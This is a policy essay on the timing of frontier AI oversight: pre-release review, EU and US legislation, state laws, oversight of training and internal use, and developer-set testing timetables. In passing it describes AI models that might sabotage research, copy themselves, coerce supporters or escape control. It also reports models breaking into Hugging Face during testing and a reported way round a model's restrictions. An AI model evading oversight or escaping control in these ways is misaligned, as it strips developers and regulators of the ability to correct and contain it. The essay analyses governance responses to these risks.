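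Stein and Dunlop (2023) worked through the comparison in *Safe before sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with data and AI. When they wrote it, developers of large models had few legal duties to disclose their work. The report draws mainly on the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices, some of which are software. These rules put the burden of proof on the company, let the regulator examine the underlying evidence instead of a summary, and continue to apply after sale.

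The paper's proposals followed the pattern of drug regulation. Developers would tell a regulator about large training runs, give independent evaluators access to their models, and need approval before releasing the most capable ones. Monitoring would continue after release. Although the paper's title refers to sale, its proposals cover far more than a single test just before release. The FDA's final review works because the agency has been receiving evidence for years by then. A body that first examined a model two weeks before launch would have to conduct its final review without that earlier evidence.

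General-purpose AI models differ from drugs in ways that make them harder to review. A company asks the FDA to approve a drug for a particular disease, at a particular dose, and reviewers can weigh its benefits and risks for those patients. A general-purpose model has no such defined use, as Lyons objected, and its developer keeps changing it. An oversight body could review only the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as help with biological weapons, and leave the rest to ordinary law. It could also require a new review after a substantial change, as the FDA does when a company significantly alters a drug or its manufacturing process.

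Models also differ from drugs in that they can injure people who have never used them, even during testing. A bad drug mostly injures those who take it, and trial volunteers have agreed to the risk. The usual comparison, which treats releasing a model like selling a drug, is therefore somewhat misleading. Internal deployment looks more like a human trial, for which the FDA requires an application.

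Reviewers also need a reliable way to judge the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and concludes that its main requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". This is a serious objection to a law that would demand a clear pass or fail immediately. Drug regulators faced the same problem when Congress required "adequate and well-controlled" studies in 1962, and the FDA did not define the term in a regulation until 1970. The legal requirement gave companies and officials a reason to develop the methods. Until AI tests improve, a reviewer would have to choose between approving models it did not understand and delaying harmless ones.

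### The European code

The European Union has adopted a milder version of review before release. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission can hear about a model before its training ends. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how a developer can meet the law's other requirements.

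Under the code's chapter on safety and security, the developer first writes a framework for managing risk, which it must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must then consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, along with any other systemic risks it identifies. It tests the model and compares the results with limits it set in the framework. If the risks are unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced them. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

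By the time of release, the developer must send a report on all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. Release does not require the AI Office's approval. The code gives the office no review period like the FDA's 30 days, so it might first read the report on the day the public starts using the model. In practice, the developer reviews its own model before release, and the AI Office checks that review afterwards.

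The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies must comply with the law whether or not they sign the voluntary code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, so Meta must demonstrate compliance by other means. The threat of fines may make developers take their own reviews seriously, but the Commission cannot retrieve a model's weights once they are published, even if it fines the developer or orders a recall.

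### Three bills in Congress

The United States already has something like a release review, though no statute creates one. An executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's later actions amount to licensing in practice. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Without that information, developers cannot prepare for a review and the public cannot judge whether the reviewers are doing their job.

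Members of Congress have proposed putting the process into law. A Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have kept advanced systems out of interstate commerce until they met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). By December 2026, there were three more detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ a good deal over when the government could act.

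| Proposal | Who would test the model | When the government could act |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release, which would need approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | When it judged a model dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal deployment, before release, and during development through limits on the growth of capabilities |

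Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is closest to drug approval. If the review stalled, the model would stay inside the company. This protects the public when the regulator is slow or understaffed, but the delay hurts the developer, which is the problem user fees were meant to solve at the FDA.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies more on the government noticing a danger and stepping in. The original version, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, also applied before release. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes an emergency power that would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict training as well as deployment. *Congress moves at tech pace* says developers would have had to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that three of the four kinds of incident required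 no actual harm. Such reports matter more when the government has a power to block than when it requires a licence, because it has to find the evidence before it can act.

Other proposals would also require the government to justify stopping a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. A threshold like this also needs to specify a probability, since almost any capable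 model carries some tiny risk of a disaster that size. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would begin oversight earliest. Maloy, its one Republican sponsor, says in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that developers should show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use". The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally, a stage that a review limited to release would miss. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had asked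 the Senate for examinations both before internal use and before release. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

Most of these measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law, but the Commerce Secretary would almost at once receive emergency powers to halt a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. During those 18 months, the secretary could probably order a halt but would have to rely largely on developers, whistleblowers and existing testers to learn of the danger.

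## The case for oversight during training and internal use

A review before release comes too late if someone has already stolen the model, or if it does damage while only its developer is using it. In January 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, argued for earlier oversight for this reason. It said that testing before sale suits cars and toys, but that a company can endanger outsiders just by possessing a powerful model or using it in private.

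Someone who stole a model's weights could misuse the model regardless of what a later release test found. METR also worries that during internal use, staff could misuse a model, or the model could commit sabotage, copy itself, or win human supporters through persuasion or coercion. It thinks a model could misbehave in these ways even during training.

Theft becomes a risk as soon as a model's weights are worth stealing, so METR concludes that training is much harder to reverse than internal use or release. If customers misuse a model, the company can take it offline, and if staff misuse it, the company can stop them using it. But if the company stops training, the weights remain on its servers, where they can be stolen. This comparison holds only for models that the developer runs itself, since nobody can recall published weights either. A developer could also delete a model it could not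 protect, though few would give up such an expensive asset.

METR concedes that testing before release can prevent many harms and is probably necessary, but it objects to relying on such tests alone. At a minimum, it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wants them to forecast what their next model will be able to do and avoid building one that their safeguards could not handle. Companies could follow most of this advice without a regulator. The argument for outside oversight is that the public bears the risk without knowing about or consenting to it, so independent experts should be able to check what companies do.

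In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London-based evaluation group, added a commercial argument. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and a company may have good reason to keep them there. A model that can do AI research helps its owner build the next model sooner, while selling it would give competitors the same help. The company's lead could then grow without outsiders seeing it. Stix and colleagues worried that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the design of its successors, and that a company could gain enormous power unnoticed. This was mostly a forecast when they wrote, but Mills's later reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far stronger than their public ones makes it more plausible. A review at release would miss the strongest models if they never reached the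 market.

### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, looked for the same weakness in legislation: the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025. They argue that all four inherit product law's assumption that a company first develops a product and then sells it.

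The first gap is unclear scope. The California and New York laws both require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. The Senate bill has a different problem, which is weak enforcement against internal use. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would ban those who did not comply from deploying a model. But the ban would apply only when a model left the developer's custody, so it would do little to deter a company that never released the model.

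The second gap is that the laws rely on occasional assessments of systems that change all the time. Staff can fine-tune an internal model every week, give it new tools or connect it to other models, and there are no customers to complain when its behavior changes. The laws mostly let the company decide which changes are big enough to matter. Suppose a company sets the limit at a 5% rise in a model's score on a dangerous skill, and weekly fine-tuning raises the score by 2%. No single week's change reaches the limit, but after 13 weeks the score is 29% higher. If the company had to compare each version with the last one assessed, instead of with the previous week's, the rise would exceed the limit in the third week.

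The third gap is that regulators lack information about internal models. Users complain about released models, researchers test them and journalists report on them, but internal models leave no such public record. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator may need to know how much computing power went into a model and what it can do to establish that a law covers it, but cannot demand those facts until it has done so. Incident reports and whistleblowers help, though usually after something has gone wrong. Regular summaries arrive earlier, but the regulator has no independent way to check them.

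Kwon and Casper suggest closing the first gap by looking at what a model does instead of what the company calls it. Duties could begin when the company relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. But only the company would know when this happens. A limit on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to verify, but a harmless model that summarises meetings all day might exceed it before a dangerous one did. A rule could combine the two, using the amount of computing power to determine when a company must report and the kind of use to determine how closely the model is examined.

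### Where the laws now attach duties

State law has changed since Kwon and Casper wrote. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect in January 2027. The frameworks and transparency reports it requires are now identical to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers.

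| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Training | Notice within two weeks of reaching, or expecting to reach, 10^25 operations | Published safety framework, including security for unreleased weights | As in California, plus registration of the developer | Published safety framework, including cybersecurity |
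| Internal use | Disputed | Review before "extensive" use, and regular confidential summaries | As in California | Framework must cover it, with regular summaries |
| Release | Detailed report to the AI Office | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Serious incidents | Deadline depends on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
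| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual audit |

New York's registration requirement partly solves the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. A large developer must identify itself to the state before it develops or operates a frontier model there, and renew the registration every two years. The state then knows which companies to ask, though not which models they have.

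California's legislators considered stronger duties for SB 53 and dropped them. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments replaced public risk assessments of internal models with confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that legislators put a duty to hire an outside evaluator into the bill in July 2025 but left it out of the final text. New York's bill lost a similar duty after fierce opposition. Both states require a developer to disclose only whether it used an outside evaluator.

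The Illinois audit applies to the company rather than to a particular model, so the auditor can check compliance and internal controls each year without waiting for the developer to declare a model finished. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must be independent and that the company must publish a redacted report. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after opening it to staff, so a developer could put several such models to work between two annual audits.

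### The European dispute over research

The table entry is "disputed" because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. A developer could argue that everything it does with an unreleased model is research and development, so the Act does not apply until release.

Kwon and Casper, who draw on Pistillo's legal analysis, read it differently. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so they argue that once staff rely on a model for their work, the company has put it into service and the exemption has ended. However, this definition applies to AI systems, meaning complete applications, whereas the duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, connects the two by treating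 a model as placed on the market when a company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Since internal use normally means connecting the model to tools and company infrastructure, Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational use.

But the same recital excludes a model used only for a company's internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would argue that writing its own code is such a process. The best reply is that a model that helps design and train the company's next commercial model may well be essential to that product. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind them, so neither side can be sure of winning.

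A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this applies to, for instance, the deliberately flawed models that safety researchers build to study, but not to a model that speeds up commercial development.

The dispute affects only when the duties begin for a model that eventually reaches European customers, but it determines whether any duties apply to a model that stays inside the company. Even on the broader reading, the AI Office would learn little about an internal model. The detailed report is not due until release, so the office would mainly have reports of serious incidents and the company's safety framework, which the code describes as "high-level".

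### SB 53 in its first year

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, noted when SB 53 was new that companies would have to address the risk of internal models evading oversight. In November 2026 it published a longer study of how to carry out the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence. The state trusts developers to design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check the claims. The paper calls the law a critical first step, but concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

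Incident reporting had already proved weak in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California found the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a report. The California Assembly analysis helps explain this finding, as it shows that amendments had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

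*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover a repeat of the July incident but not a model that sabotaged research inside OpenAI, since that would involve no third party's data. However, OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get round a company's internal security.

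Companies may also break the promises that SB 53 makes them publish. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. Outsiders could make this allegation, whether or not it is right, because they knew the models existed and could see what was missing. They could not do the same for an internal model, because only the state receives its risk summary.

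### Notice, safety cases and permission to train

Some proposals would begin oversight at the start of training. The mildest would require developers to give notice of large training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report runs of more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters, all of them in use for every token, and 20 trillion tokens of data would need

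6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which exceeds both the European and the former American thresholds. The developer has to reserve the chips well in advance, so it can hardly plead surprise. The drawback is that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold will miss models that it was meant to catch.

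A stronger proposal is for developers to write a safety case before training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and operators of nuclear plants have long had to write them. Before training, there is no model to test yet, so the argument has to be conditional. The developer could predict a range of capabilities from smaller models and show that its security and monitoring would cope with the top of that range. It would also commit to testing snapshots of the model during training and to stopping training if the results exceeded the predicted range. An oversight body could check whether the safeguards existed and whether the rule for stopping was clear.

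SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to have a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down. CSIS observes that the states later enacted milder laws, close to existing industry practice, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived the shutdown requirement.

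Newsom has since moved back towards it. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. They are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). However, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators agree to make them urgent. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore take effect too late to cover models trained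 that year.

The most demanding proposal is to require developers to get approval before training. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for training runs above set amounts of computing power. The closest proposal in Congress is the draft SAFE AI Act, which would limit how fast capabilities may grow. Approval makes most sense to people who think that merely possessing certain models would be too dangerous, since any later check would then be too late. It also requires the most foresight, because an official deciding before a run starts has only the safety case to go on and may refuse a harmless project or approve a dangerous one because of a bad forecast. Requiring notice instead takes much less foresight and lets the oversight body know when to start looking.

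### What data-protection authorities have done

European regulators have already intervened in AI training under the General Data Protection Regulation, a law unrelated to catastrophic risk. The regulation governs almost any use of personal data by a company, so it applies to training a model on people's posts, even if the developer never releases the model. The Irish Data Protection Commission usually takes the lead with American technology companies because many have their European headquarters in Ireland.

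In May 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that from 26 June it would train its models on adults' public posts. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries. On 14 June, after talks with the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta paused the plan. The commission then asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position. In December the board said that a developer might be able to train on personal data without consent if it had a legitimate interest that people's rights did not override. It also said that an authority could, in some cases, order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully.

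Meta began training on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than planned. A few days earlier, a court in Cologne had refused a consumer group's request to stop the training. Before it began, Meta had given users clearer notices and an easier way to object, and had added steps to remove identifying details from the data. The Irish commission had changed the terms of the training before any of the posts went into the model.

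The commission stepped in later with X, after training had begun. The company had been using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot since 7 May 2024, and many users found out only in July, when they noticed a setting that was on by default. In August the commission asked the Irish High Court to intervene, the first time it had used that power. Within days X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made the promise permanent. The commission dropped the court case, but in April 2025 it opened a wider inquiry into whether X had trained Grok lawfully. It had also opened an inquiry into whether Google had assessed the risks to people's data before training its PaLM 2 model, as the law can require.

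On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks, then restored access with better privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT without a proper legal basis, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The order interrupted the service but left the data in the model. The Irish talks with Meta affected what Meta could put into its model without inconveniencing users, though the delay hurt Meta.

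These cases show that a regulator can act during training if the law applies to something the developer does at that stage. They are less encouraging about the information gap. People outside the companies could complain because Meta had to notify its users and X's setting was visible to anyone who looked. A laboratory that trained a model on licensed text and computer code might give no such sign. The Irish commission was also protecting people's data, so it had no reason to ask whether Grok could help with a cyberattack.

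### Objections and replies

Early oversight could be expensive. A hold on a training run leaves equipment idle. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, so a two-week hold would cost about $67 million. Reports and inspections also take time from the staff who know most about safety. But evaluators can test a saved snapshot while training continues, so an oversight body could use holds as sparingly as the FDA does in drug trials. Kwon and Casper add that developers already manage these risks for the models they sell, and that applying the same practices to comparable internal models would not necessarily require a new system of regulation.

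Leaks are a more awkward problem, because theft is one of the dangers early oversight should reduce. Each evaluator with access to the weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack, and rivals might learn what to copy from a written account of a model's abilities. METR itself accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. Inspectors can lower the risk by working on the developer's premises and leaving the weights where they are. Nuclear regulators already keep inspectors at power plants, and drug regulators routinely handle trade secrets. The drawback is that the public has to trust the inspectors, since it cannot read the same material.

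Researchers also have reason to worry about their freedom, because laboratories may run fewer experiments if the law treats each one as a deployment. A high threshold for computing power would exempt most universities and small companies. For large developers, duties could depend on whether the company relies on a model or gives it access to sensitive systems, so that a contained experiment would not trigger them. The law should also avoid punishing developers merely for finding and reporting something alarming, or it will discourage them from looking for problems.

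The last objection is that there is nothing stable to regulate. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and that compulsory transparency is the right place to start. This is a persuasive argument against requiring an unfinished model to reach a set test score, because the model may have changed by the time the results are ready. It is much less persuasive against rules about the developer's premises and practices. Inspectors can ask who may copy the weights, what the model can reach on the network and whether anyone reads the logs, and the answers need not change each time the developer fine-tunes the model.

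## The case for following the developer's own timetable

Rules for an unfinished model are hard to write partly because outsiders don't know when it will next change. The developer does know, so an oversight body could defer to the developer on when a system is ready for examination and schedule its work around that date. The body could still run hard tests and publish unwelcome results, but it would give up control over when the examination starts and usually over how long it lasts.

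### What the developer knows

Developers know which versions of a model they hope to release and which they will soon discard. An oversight body that sets its own review date may spend three weeks testing a version the developer has already abandoned. The results would describe a model nobody will use, and the developer could fairly dismiss them.

Evaluators are also scarce. Suppose a government institute has four teams and a full evaluation takes one team three weeks, so the institute can complete about 69 a year. If five developers each produce four important models a year, it can evaluate all 20 finished models and still have time for follow-up work. Evaluating six snapshots of each model would take 120 evaluations, so the institute would have to skip some models or rush them all. It could run shorter tests on the snapshots, but it would still want the developer to say which snapshots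 matter.

Evaluators also have reason to defer to developers because many have no legal right to see a model before release. The UK AI Security Institute relies on laboratories' permission to test their models. The American standards institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not cover every frontier developer. Companies can also withdraw from a pilot scheme run by METR. An evaluator that insists on a date the developer finds inconvenient may lose access altogether, and testing on the developer's timetable is usually better than not testing at all.

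An evaluator that needs the developer to invite it to test the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. If it asks for a month of access and is offered a week, it also has little choice but to accept.

### Thirty days, counted backwards

The clearest attempt to write deference into government policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It covers only models' ability to attack or defend computer systems. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop classified tests of that ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision while it is still developing the model.

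If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government can also help choose those partners. The order disclaims mandatory preclearance and permits as well as mandatory licensing.

Because the period counts back from a date the developer chooses, the developer controls when the review begins. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, before the order existed, but its dates illustrate the effect. A full 30-day review before the announcement would have begun on 8 March, after 12 days of widespread internal use. If Anthropic had then moved the announcement two weeks earlier, the government would have had 16 days. If it had kept the model for its own staff, the 30 days would never have started. And since 30 days is a maximum, a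 developer could give the government three days and still follow the order.

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days. The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over concerns about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, helped persuade him to hold back the draft and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

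Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 also changed the stage at which officials would have seen the model. If the draft counted back from the same point, 90 days before the Mythos announcement would have been 7 January, nearly seven weeks before the model went into widespread internal use, so officials could have seen an early version while Anthropic was still developing it. With 30 days, they would have seen the model only after the company had begun to rely on it.

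It is also unclear what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished. The Brennan Center thinks the developer could then release the model, since the arrangement is voluntary, whereas under the MONITOR Act the model would have to stay inside the company. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody has defined when the period starts or what would justify extending it (De Mooy, 2026). She would set a maximum length and let the developer release the model when it expires, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. That is close to how the FDA treats a new drug trial, and it would make reviewers bear the consequences of their own delays. But it only works if the reviewers have enough staff, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for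 the tests, had lost about a third of its workforce.

### How voluntary the system became

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned officials of a way to get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The classified tests had not started, so the government overrode a developer's timetable before there was a system for respecting it.

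The government next asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so on 26 June the company released it to a small group of partners instead of the public. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes officials approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). But a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

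The official had a point about the law. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in June that the administration could not have created a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models offline, which made a request harder to refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary" system of approval, and the Center for American Progress, which usually takes the other side on technology policy, agrees.

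The government finished the detailed framework in early August but had still not published it in October. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview they gave to industry. These developers' timing matters most because nobody can recall published weights.

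Secrecy also makes the tests hard to check. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not take money from AI developers, assess the tests. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

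On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety practices, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. In early December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

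By December 2026, a developer could legally refuse to take part, but only by risking an export-control order. In practice, the developer proposes a release date and the government decides whether to accept it, using criteria the public cannot read. This arrangement is a poor test of deference, because companies were cooperating under an implied threat. But it does suggest that a government worried about a model will not defer for long, whatever its order says, and that it may then act with less notice and explanation than a statute would require.

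### The queue for British testers

The British institute's access shows how easily goodwill can disappear, even when neither the evaluator nor the developer has acted to end it. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without first giving it to the institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before.

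The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the models went to partners "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

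Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the Politico report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get to test them, the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

A reasonable argument for testing in sequence is that each additional tester is another possible source of leaks. But the American review could use up all the time before release, leaving the British none. If a developer allows 30 days and the first agency takes 25, the second has five. The two bodies could have tested the model in parallel, or the Americans could have shared their results.

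The dispute was short. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so companies could again give the institute early access without displeasing the White House (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The institute regained its place in the developers' timetables but had no more power to keep that place than before. A British law could require access to any model offered in Britain, but it would do little to secure access to a model like Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations.

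### Less time to test

A developer that sets the timetable can also shorten it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to assess its latest models, down from months, according to eight people familiar with the tests. Some testers had less than a week for the forthcoming o3 model. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

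OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. This is plausible up to a point, since a set of questions that once took experts weeks to ask can take a computer an afternoon. But automation helps less with finding an ability that nobody has thought to look for, which is the problem the GPT-4 tester described.

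A few days later OpenAI released o3, and METR wrote that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools. METR thought that more effort would probably have produced better performance. In the same week, OpenAI revised its safety framework, saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to do so only after confirming that the risk had changed, and to announce the decision publicly. Even with those conditions, OpenAI was openly acknowledging that a rival's timetable could affect its own.

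There is little later evidence, and it does not show a steady decline in testing time. Outside testers had three weeks with GPT-5, more than some had with o3 but far less than the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4. The British institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, though the White House was as responsible for that as Anthropic. The government's own reviews could have provided better figures, but De Mooy notes that the administration reportedly told its testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. She suggests publishing annual statistics on how many models officials reviewed, for how long and with what result. These would reveal little to an attacker and would show whether testing periods are shrinking.

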